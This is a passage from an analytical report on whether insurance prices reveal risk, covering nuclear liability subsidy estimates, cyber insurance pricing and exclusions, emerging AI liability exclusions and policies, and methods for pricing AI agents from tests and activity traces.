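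Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance policy. The policy pays the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. Under that assumption, the whole premium has to pay for small accidents, so the curve must imply many of them. Because the curve is smooth, it also implies too many accidents just above $160 million, where the cap applies.

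Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, describe the corrected calculation. With the damage q in millions of dollars, the curve has to meet two conditions:

- the average yearly value of q, counting no accident for more than 160, is 0.28
- the yearly probability that q is more than 10,000 is 0.0000008

Heyes and Liston-Heyes assume a log-logistic curve, which puts the yearly chance of damage greater than q at 1/(1 + c × q^b). Earlier research had derived this shape from a model in which a serious accident results from a chain of independent failures. The two conditions determine b and c. They obtain a subsidy of $13.3 million per reactor-year under the original cap and $2.3 million under the higher one, between a ninth and a quarter of the earlier estimates.

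Even the corrected figures are hard to reconcile with the two conditions. About $9 million of the $13.3 million is expected damage, equivalent to a $10 billion accident about every 1,100 reactor-years, but the second condition allows an accident of that size only once in 1.25 million reactor-years. A log-logistic curve that meets both conditions exactly (with b about 1.24 and c about 13.6) gives a subsidy of only about $0.1 million. The fitting method may explain the difference. For each condition, Heyes and Liston-Heyes divided the value from the curve by the target, then looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios close to one. They write that this makes both ratios close to one, but the product would also be one if one ratio were ten and the other a tenth.

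Heyes and Liston-Heyes's Canadian results show how little the premium reveals about the largest accidents. The premium for a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, was C$125,000 a year for C$75 million of cover. They combined this one premium with each of ten expert opinions about the worst case, and the estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor-year depending on the opinion used.

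Heyes later rejected the approach altogether in an article for the Cato Institute (2002), calling both sets of American estimates "at best, unreliable". He guessed that the subsidy could be anything from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true probabilities and sets the premium accordingly, but Heyes wrote that "no such person exists". He thought insurers and the public were equally ignorant of them. This objection is strongest for accidents far above the insurer's limit, because an insurer has more reason and opportunity to learn how well each plant is run than to learn the probability of such accidents.

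### Rating individual plants

ANI inspects the plants it insures and gives each an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that usually keeps its scores private. He does not say how strong these correlations are.

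The correlation suggests that ANI's engineers can recognise a badly run plant. It does not show that they know something the regulator has missed, because they may have read the NRC's reports. A better test would be whether plants with poor ANI ratings later had more trouble than others with the same NRC assessment. Even if the ratings contain no new information, publishing them could give outsiders a substitute for the private industry scores.

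The full premium would be a worse guide to safety. In 1981, liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 per reactor, and Chernick and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the reactor's size and to the number of people and the value of property nearby. A well-run plant near a city could therefore have a higher premium than a poorly run one in the countryside.

### An unusual insurance market

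Several features of this market make premiums easier to interpret than in other markets. Large plants have to buy the cover, so the safest owners cannot drop out and leave the insurer with the riskiest ones. Fewer than 100 reactors are operating, all at fixed sites, so engineers can visit every one. The law channels liability to the plant's operator, whose policy also covers its suppliers. A single insurer therefore pays the first claims from an accident, and nobody has to argue about which company's policy applies, as they might after an AI accident.

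The same features also remove some checks on the price. Owners must buy the cover even if they think the premium is too high, and ANI is the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States. No rival can push the price below the expected losses to win customers, but ANI can also charge more than a competitive market would allow, and outsiders have no second insurer's quote to compare with ANI's.

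## Cyber insurance as the closest precedent

A market for AI insurance would probably look more like cyber insurance than nuclear insurance. American nuclear insurers cover fewer than 100 reactors through a single pool. In cyber insurance, hundreds of insurers compete for millions of customers, the technology changes every year, and one fault in a popular program can affect thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers have sold cyber cover for almost 30 years, and in the United States many of them have to file their pricing formulas with regulators, who publish them.

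### From silent cover to separate policies

Insurers at first covered cyber losses implicitly in ordinary policies, later excluded them, and now mostly sell the cover separately. These stages overlapped for more than two decades. AIG underwrote the first separate policy in 1997, according to a book summary from getAbstract. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, and companies with a security certificate got a 25% discount. Most companies did not buy such a policy, but they could still try to claim on their property or liability insurance, which usually didn't mention cyber attacks, if hackers damaged their data.

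Liability insurers were the first to start closing this gap. In 2001 the Insurance Services Office changed its standard liability policy so that electronic data no longer counted as tangible property, and in 2014 it introduced an exclusion for data breaches. Many property insurers waited until after NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, lost in the New Jersey courts, and settled in January 2024. Leung and colleagues trace the industry's concern about silent cyber cover to NotPetya, and note that Lloyd's required property policies to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses by 2020. The first separate cyber policy had appeared 23 years earlier.

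Separate cyber policies also took a long time to become a large business. American cyber premiums were still below $1 billion in 2012. The share of one global broker's clients with cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2021). NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that by 2024, policies covering only cyber risks brought in 96% of American insurers' cyber premiums, although 55% of all policies with cyber cover were still cheap add-ons to other insurance.

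### Pricing the market as a whole

Trout argues that insurers have priced cyber catastrophes fairly well in total. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion and the WannaCry attack about $60 million, yet the American cyber loss ratio was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Even among insurers of the largest and most complex risks, only about one in 20 paid out more than it earned in premiums between 2015 and 2017. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports showed no substantial rise in insurance prices.

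American cyber insurers' loss ratio for 2017, 32.4%, was low partly because other insurers paid for losses from NotPetya, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. American insurers collected $2.25 billion in cyber premiums in 2019 and less in 2017, so their claims for 2017 came to less than $730 million, or about a quarter of the insured loss from NotPetya alone. Most of that loss must have fallen on insurers abroad or on property insurers such as Merck's, which had not charged for the risk.

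Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, increased insurers' losses on cyber policies. Loss ratios rose to roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021, and prices then rose too. The table uses NAIC's figures for insurers based in the United States.

| Year | Cyber premiums | Policies | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
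| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |

The average premium rose by 88% in 2021. GAO reported that insurers had also lowered coverage limits for certain sectors, including healthcare and education.

Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when criminals exploited people's fear and the sudden move to working from home. He therefore counts them as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. He adds that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. NAIC's figures don't support his claim about premiums, because the average policy cost 2.4 times as much in 2024 as in 2019 (though some of the increase may reflect higher limits or larger customers). His explanation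 also does little to reassure an outsider who wants to know whether cyber premiums reflect the chance of a cyber loss, whatever triggers the attacks.

An insurer can also keep its loss ratio on target without foresight, because it can usually raise prices at the next yearly renewal after heavy losses. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes have also helped keep the business profitable. Some serious attacks hardly affect insurers. The SolarWinds breach of 2020 alarmed the US government, but its costs were largely uninsured.

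For the rarest catastrophes, the record is too short to test estimates. A 2023 estimate puts the insured loss from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe in the United States at $30 billion. That adds $120 million a year to expected claims, or about 1% of that year's premiums. If such a catastrophe came once in 50 years instead, it would add about 6% of premiums, but a given decade would still have an 82% chance of passing without one.

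The latest figures show prices falling as losses rise. Claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, according to NAIC. In 2025 the loss ratio reached 53%, its highest level since the ransomware surge, but in early 2026 prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News said that insurers had raised prices immediately after the earlier surge, but this time were cutting them faster. A loss ratio of 53% is still within the usual target range, so insurers can afford some cuts. But anyone using cyber insurance prices to measure the danger would have concluded that it was shrinking.

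Total premiums are also hard to interpret. They rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion in 2025, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of the increase to one insurer moving business from an offshore company. Fitch Ratings instead put growth at nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

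### Pricing the individual firm

Insurers could estimate total losses correctly and still be unable to tell a careful firm from a careless one. The best evidence on this comes from insurers' filings. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017.

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they set their prices. Many said they had no reliable claims data. Some relied on published surveys or their underwriters' judgment, and others adapted prices from other kinds of insurance. One used ten years of claims trends from policies covering pension plan managers. Another admitted that it had had no claims in three years. Several had studied their competitors' rates, and some insurers appear to have guessed. When insurers copy each other's rates, similar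 prices from ten of them may reflect only one estimate of the risk.

Sixty-nine filings contained a distinct rate schedule, the set of tables an underwriter uses to calculate a premium. Nineteen schedules used flat rates, four of them with an adjustment for broad hazard groups. The other 50 started from a base rate and adjusted it for factors such as the limit, the industry and past claims. Thirty-nine of these, more than half of all the schedules, also adjusted it for the firm's security. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that cyber pricing mostly ignores security is therefore too broad, at least for these filings.

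Romanosky's slides on the study, published by the Federal Trade Commission, reproduce parts of several schedules. One flat-rate schedule lists a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack, a figure outsiders usually have to infer, and an average cost of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. With 35% of the premium set aside as a profit load, the price is $153. But insurers who priced this way took their estimates from industry and academic reports, so outsiders could have found most of the filing's information elsewhere.

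Other schedules in the slides by Romanosky and colleagues show how much size mattered compared with security. In one, the base premium for $1 million of cover rises from $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for a company with $100 billion. A Californian insurer multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the customer had a security policy and kept it up to date, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it had no policy, so a customer without one could have paid up to 50% more. The insurer multiplied several such factors together, so a firm's answers could have changed its premium a good deal.

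Those answers were a poor guide to how secure a firm was. Romanosky and colleagues examined 34 questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. The questionnaires often asked whether a firm had a security policy but hardly ever what the policy required. Only one asked how much the firm spent on security. The study found no substantial change in the questionnaires over the years.

In one schedule, $25 million of cover costs about nine times as much as $1 million. Such price differences are not always evidence about cyber risk. At least one insurer had taken its factors for higher limits from its professional liability policies, so an outsider who analysed them would have learned about the size of claims against professionals rather than about cyber attacks.

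Romanosky (2022) concludes in *Cybersecurity Insurance and Employee Benefit Plans* that insurers still do not know which security measures reduce risk most, and proposes matching the answers on firms' applications with their later claims. The same method could test the outside scans of customers' systems that cyber insurers have since adopted. A scan can find an unpatched server, but to set a fair surcharge, an insurer needs to know how much more often firms with unpatched servers make claims.

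### What lawyers kept out of the record

Insurers might have learned this from the claims they paid if someone had recorded how each attack succeeded, but lawyers often advised against keeping such records. Insurers were partly responsible, because they influence whom a policyholder calls after a breach. In *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, Woods and Böhme (2021) studied 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and firms that respond to breaches. They concluded that insurers had created a private order by controlling which firms get the work.

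A lawyer often directs a company's response to a breach. Communications with a lawyer can be privileged, so a court normally can't make the company hand them to people who are suing it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, attribute lawyers' dominant role partly to this promise of confidentiality. But the protection is not reliable. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside investigator's report on a breach, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write a report.

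*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people who work in security, law and insurance. It found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write formal reports or even record the steps needed to fix the system, and that they restrict access to any documents that exist. The contracts and communication rules that lawyers introduce also slow the response. After such a case, the insurer knows what the breach cost but may not know how the attacker got in, whereas boiler insurers could count boiler defects by type.

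Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That would give insurers better data, but policyholders would still worry that their opponents in court could obtain the report. Unless the law protects such reports, some policyholders would probably resist.

### From cyber to AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat more than cyber insurers' crude pricing. In their account, cyber insurers also did little to improve security and competed for market share. Competition makes it hard for an insurer to be strict, because a customer that dislikes an expensive requirement can go to a rival that doesn't impose it. The recent price cuts, made while losses were rising, fit this account. So does the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025), which finds that most cyber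 policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent one.

However, insurers can make customers safer even when they cannot price risk precisely. An underwriter who knows only that multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) stops many attacks can refuse to insure companies that do not require it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' unease about cyber risk in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication an industry standard.

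Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers' questionnaires filed up to 2017 asked about multi-factor authentication less often than about other technical measures. Insurers seem to have insisted on it mainly after the ransomware losses, when regulators and software companies were also promoting it, so it is hard to say how much of the change they caused. Security experts had already recommended it for years, so insurers put useful pressure on firms but did not reveal a danger that outsiders had missed. AI insurers could also require safeguards that clearly work, though so far there are probably fewer of these for AI agents than for logins.

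Cyber insurance gives little support to Trout's argument that even crude premiums restrain activity, because the effect there was probably tiny. Under the schedule with the $45,000 base premium, a company with $100 billion in assets would have paid about $400,000 for $25 million of cover, before adjustments for industry and security. Hardly any company of that size would delete a customer database to save part of that premium. At a rate of 8%, $1 billion of cover would cost an AI developer $80 million a year. Its managers would notice that expense, but it is still small compared with what the largest developers spend on computing.

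### What outsiders could see

Filing rules gave outsiders an unusually good view of cyber insurers' formulas, but did not reveal the answers a particular firm gave or the premium it paid. The formulas are also becoming harder to see, because more cyber insurance is sold through the surplus lines market, which takes on risks that ordinary insurers avoid and is exempt from many of the filing rules. Surplus lines insurers' share of American insurers' cyber premiums grew from 27% in 2019 to 61% in 2024, according to NAIC's data, and to nearly two-thirds in 2025, according to AM Best.

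Of the three conditions for a useful signal, cyber insurers partly met the first, because firms told them about past breaches and security practices that the public did not know about. They met the second only crudely, by adjusting prices based on questionnaires and later by requiring a few basic safeguards. They met the third for the market as a whole, because outsiders could see average prices change, but the sharp rise in 2021 came after a wave of ransomware attacks that had already been in the news. They did not meet the third for individual firms, because outsiders could not see which companies insurers had charged more or refused to cover.

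## AI exclusions and AI policies for companies that use the technology

Insurers took more than two decades to move most cyber risk out of ordinary policies and into separate ones. They are excluding AI risk and selling separate cover for it at about the same time. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard AI exclusion to their general liability policies, and several companies were already selling policies that explicitly cover AI losses.

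### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also drafted the virus exclusion of 2006, published the new wording in July 2025. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copyright infringement in advertisements, if the harm arises out of generative AI.
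- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. A customer hurt by following a chatbot's instructions could still have a claim that the policy covers.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products already sold and work already finished.

All three are optional. An insurer can ignore them, or file them with state regulators and then decide which customers' policies will include them.

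The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition clearly includes chatbots and probably agents that write code. Even so, ISO's parent company, Verisk, told the Wall Street Journal that it is considering separate exclusions for AI agents, according to the report in the Hindustan Times.

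The words "arising out of" could make the exclusions apply broadly. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes a hypothetical structural failure caused partly by an error in an AI-assisted drawing. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even if engineers had checked and approved the drawing.

Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability and fiduciary liability (claims over the management of employee benefit plans). It applies to claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from an AI system. Most companies now use AI somewhere, so if a court read the exclusion literally, these policies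 would cover little.

The insurer Hamilton's exclusion, quoted by Policyholder Pulse, lists examples of generative AI, including Bard, a chatbot Google renamed in 2024. Product lists go out of date quickly, which may be one reason ISO chose a general definition.

### What a filing shows

Insurers began filing the ISO forms within a month of publication. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that a review by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Bloomberg Law gives 2,369 as the number of exclusions filed for general liability policies, but in the review it is the number in force across several kinds of policy, including professional liability and umbrella cover.

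The 4,078 records could come from about 80 insurers, or fewer if some filed several forms, because an insurer that files one form in all 50 places creates 50 records. A form being in force means only that the insurer may use it. When Insurance Journal asked Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, how many insurers were adopting them, he did not know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said its extent might not be known until more policies came up for renewal. Bloomberg Law described the rollout as limited so far.

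An insurer may file an AI exclusion without planning to use it. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. It told the Illinois regulator that AI claims would "likely increase over time" but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to *The coverage gap*.

An insurer's choice between the forms would be more informative. An insurer that used only CG 40 48 would show that it worried about lawsuits over AI-generated content but was still willing to pay for physical injuries. Berkley's exclusion is also better evidence than AIG's filing, because Berkley drafted its own wording. But it is ambiguous evidence about accidents, because many claims against directors concern what a company told shareholders about its AI, and an insurer could want to avoid those claims even if the systems worked well.

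Lawsuits are a plausible reason for AI exclusions in general. AI-related suits in the United States rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study. Carrier Management notes that the data came from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. The largest categories it lists are patent claims, at 11.9%, and copyright claims, at 11.2%. An insurer could exclude AI because of cases like these without having a view on whether AI agents are safe.

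Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon gives a different reason. According to *The coverage gap*, he told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. If such a fault cost 5,000 policyholders $1 million each, insurers would owe $5 billion, ten times as much as for a $500 million loss at one company.

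An insurer that feared only a fault in a shared model could write a narrower exclusion. Trout and colleagues recommend one that excludes losses caused by a failure of the underlying model but leaves the policyholder's own mistakes covered. They concede that it would be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused the loss. The ISO forms avoid that problem by excluding both, so an outsider can't tell from the wording whether an insurer fears one shared fault or many separate ones.

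Competition may decide how often insurers use the exclusions. In his letter of October 2026, Nick Studer of Marsh argued that the exclusions would lead to more disputes over coverage, though he accepted that AI agents create "genuinely novel exposures". Marsh has promised to recommend other insurers when one insists on an exclusion, which is a serious threat because Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker. Many insurers may give way because capital is plentiful. If they do, the absence of exclusions would not show that insurers think AI is safe.

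The filings also don't show some of the ways insurers are reducing AI cover. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers that narrow a definition or revise the basic policy form, so that a policy can lose its AI cover without containing anything called an AI exclusion. The filing counts also leave out the surplus lines market. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now and finds the broadest exclusions in policies that protect managers.

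### Silent cover and what underwriters know

Aon estimated in March 2026 or earlier that more than 90% of insured AI risk was silent, so the estimate may not reflect many policies renewed with the new exclusions.

That percentage could fall without companies becoming better insured. Suppose insurers cover $100 billion of AI risk, $90 billion of it silently. If they exclude half of the silent part and sell no new AI policies, they cover $55 billion, $45 billion of it silently. The silent share falls from 90% to 82% only because companies have lost cover.

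In the Lloyd's survey, nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues read this gap as a sign that underwriters underestimate the risk. But the Lloyd's result is harder to interpret because underwriters who never intended to cover AI had little reason to ask about it.

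Both results could be accurate. A company that uses a chatbot to draft emails, with staff checking every one, may manage its AI adequately without a system for governing autonomous agents, because it has no such agents. Lloyd's underwriters may also insure better-run companies than the average one in Deloitte's survey, although Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. A better test would be to have underwriters rate particular clients and then have auditors examine the same clients.

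A more basic problem is that the underwriters may have been guessing. Trout and colleagues cite a warning that many insurers do not know how exposed they are to AI because "they're not asking those questions". The paper suggests questions for underwriters to ask, such as whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how often staff override it, and what happened in earlier incidents. The answers would give underwriters information that the public does not have, which would be much stronger evidence than an opinion about clients in general.

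An insurer that excludes AI losses gains nothing by inspecting a customer's AI systems. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, therefore urges insurers to make good risk management a condition of cover instead of excluding AI losses. It points to cyber insurance as a model, although cyber insurers' questionnaires were often a poor guide to how secure a firm was.

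### Policies that cover AI by name

There is now a small market for affirmative cover, insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The table combines details from Leung and colleagues' catalogue of products, the Hindustan Times and *The coverage gap*.

| Seller | On sale since | Main cover | Limit or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | An AI system performs worse than its vendor guaranteed | Up to $50 million |
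| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability for made-up answers and other model errors | $25 million since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | Liability for failures of AI agents | $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Coalition | December 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Addition to a cyber policy |
| Testudo | January 2026 | AI liability | Separate policy for mid-sized companies |
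| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | Injury, property damage and advertising claims | Policy for small and medium-sized businesses |

The policies cover quite different events. Under Munich Re's, the vendor of an AI system promises its customers a certain level of performance, and the insurance pays what the vendor owes if the system falls short. The customer does not have to prove negligence. HSB's policy covers roughly what CG 40 47 excludes. HSB's examples include a chatbot that writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance, causing a flood in a customer's home. Trades Coverage nevertheless found no separate product approved by state regulators that would replace the excluded cover for building contractors.

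Buyers also have to check the exclusions in these policies. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a model that the policyholder has declared, and only when used for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Taken literally, that could rule out any product built on a large language model, since even the developers of these models cannot fully explain their outputs. QBE, which covers fines under the EU's AI Act, requires policyholders to show that they follow the Act's governance rules.

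Outsiders can see some of the coverage limits, but the catalogue by Leung and colleagues contains no premiums. Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive, in short supply and often narrow, which indicates that prices are high but not how high. Without a premium, outsiders can't calculate the rate on line (the premium divided by the limit), so a $50 million limit shows only that an insurer was willing to risk that sum at some price.

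Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 threats, such as made-up answers and stolen data, and 26 insurance products or exclusions. Three people then judged from public documents whether each product covered each threat, excluded it or left the matter open. They found no public position for 969 of the 1,430 combinations, and classed 53% of the other 461 as affirmative cover, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded.

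This differs from Aon's figure of more than 90% silent partly because Aon estimated how much insured risk is silent, while Leung and colleagues counted each combination once, no matter how many companies had bought the product. Their choice of products also affected the result. Fourteen of the 26, or 54%, were affirmative AI products, so it is not surprising that about half of the positions they found were affirmative.

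The researchers also counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, even if they had not seen the contract, and they describe their figures for affirmative cover as an upper bound. By this count, AIUC's policy covers 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re's covers 12, although Munich Re has been selling its product for seven years longer. Berkley's absolute exclusion removes cover for 39 of the threats.

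The most useful result is that Leung and colleagues found no product that protects insurers against correlated losses, in which a single model failure causes claims from many of their customers. Kalinich would expect this gap. Insurers are willing to name and cover individual AI mistakes, at least in their marketing.

### Turning test results into a price

AI insurers have few past claims to work from, so some of them test the customer's system instead. Trout and colleagues describe a method that starts from three quantities:

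expected loss = cost per failure × failures per use × amount of use

Testers run the system on realistic tasks to see how often it fails. They also attack it (red teaming) to see how much damage a failure could do. The insurer estimates usage from the customer's records, or takes revenue as a rough substitute. It then adjusts the result for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry, and adds a charge for correlated losses.

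Suppose an airline's AI customer service agent handles 200,000 requests a year. Testers give it 2,000 realistic requests, and it invents a refund in ten of them, or 0.5%. The insurer should expect about 1,000 invented refunds a year. If one in ten costs the airline $300, the expected loss is $30,000, and at a loss ratio of 50% the premium is $60,000.

The method works much less well for rare failures. Suppose the same agent also has a one-in-a-million chance per request of deleting a database, at a cost of $5 million. With 200,000 requests a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, more than 30 times the loss from invented refunds. But a test with 2,000 requests has only a 0.2% chance of revealing the failure. Red teaming might show that the agent can delete the database, but not how often it would do so in normal use, because the testers were trying to make it fail. The insurer would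 have to guess the rate, refuse to cover that kind of loss, or set a low limit.

Tests can still distinguish one company's product from another's. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results differed dramatically even though the models were similarly capable, apparently because their safeguards differed. A price based on such tests could therefore reflect how a particular system behaves, unlike cyber insurers' prices, which were based on revenue and industry.

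That information goes out of date quickly. The length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. A company that kept upgrading its agent could end a one-year policy with a system that can handle tasks eight times as long as those in the original test. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires new tests every quarter. An insurer can also limit the policy to the model it tested, but then a routine update could leave the customer without cover.

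The amount of use also changes quickly. AIUC estimates that between 2023 and 2025, reported AI incidents about doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80% over the two years. AIUC acknowledges that the data are noisy, and it benefits if AI looks insurable. If the estimate is right, total incidents still quadrupled, and an insurer that charged every customer a flat premium would have lost money even though the technology was becoming more reliable.

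Leung and colleagues note that this market consists mostly of managing general agents, including AIUC, Armilla and Testudo. These firms choose customers and set terms on behalf of insurers, who pay most or all of the claims if a test misses something. A managing general agent that approves a bad system may lose commissions or its contract with the insurer, so its position is closer to an auditor's than an ordinary insurer's would be.

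### Pricing agents from their activity records

An insurer could learn more by watching an agent work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from the agent's trace, a record of its messages and every action it took with a software tool.

Their method sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It scores each action mainly by whether anyone can undo it, and also by how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. An action that is fully reversible scores zero whatever its other features. The method combines these scores with facts about the customer to estimate the expected claim:

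L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is the degree to which the loss can be attributed to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer agrees to bear. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. The last part is the average payment after subtracting the deductible and applying the limit. Suppose p is 2%, v is 0.8, ρ is 10% and S is $300,000, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000, or $2,880.

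Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for every user of a product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task. Basing the price on the trace and the customer's circumstances reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would tend to leave, which is the adverse selection that Akerlof described.

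The size of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses with their own rules, from the same traces and customer details that their method uses to set prices. A method with access to those details was bound to do better than one without them. They calculated the losses this way because no insurer has published a large set of claims caused by AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the dollar amounts, and they do not offer their results as actual insurance rates.

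A separate check on 5,000 real coding runs suggests that traces contain limited information about danger. The action scores reached 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their simpler score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it is high.

They also found that accurate prices did not reduce losses. The worst losses fell only when the insurer used the trace to stop an agent before a dangerous action. On the real coding traces, stopping or reviewing the agent when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but reviewed 51% of tasks, compared with 19% with this rule. These savings also depend on the calculated losses.

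If insurers did collect such records, they could see near misses that never led to a claim and the customer may not have noticed. Outsiders would not see the records, and a customer might object to giving an insurer a full account of its work. The approach also needs many comparable records from agents with a fixed job and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set their own goals or improve themselves, because an insurer would have no comparable history for estimating their losses.

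## Insurance for the companies that build the most capable AI

An insurer can test a customer service agent on a few thousand realistic requests because it knows what job the agent does. A frontier developer sells its models to millions of users for purposes that nobody can list in advance, and it usually releases new models before a one-year policy runs out. Only a handful of such companies exist, so an insurer also can't average its losses over many of them. Outsiders would probably learn more from these companies' insurance than from most other policies, but the public evidence consists mainly of one disputed coverage limit, a few passages in a prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public) and remarks by people in the insurance trade.

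### How much cover developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of the broker Aon. According to a Reuters summary by Bipasha Dey, another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits against the company. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

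Even if the figure is right, OpenAI might not be able to claim $300 million for one accident. Trout notes that policies generally cap the payment for a single claim far below the total for the year, and that many lawsuits over the same error can count as one claim.

OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money for legal costs and creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive pays claims with its parent's money, so the parent still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. Trout says a captive's attractions include less information sharing, lower costs and direct access to reinsurers. An outsider could learn little from the premium OpenAI paid to its own captive, because OpenAI would be on both sides of the deal. But if the captive bought reinsurance, a reinsurer with its own money at stake would have to judge the risk.

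Anthropic was paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Sellers reports that the company confirmed in its prospectus that insurance did not pay the full amount. The settlement shows that a developer can owe much more than its insurance covers, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the models are, because the authors sued over pirated books.

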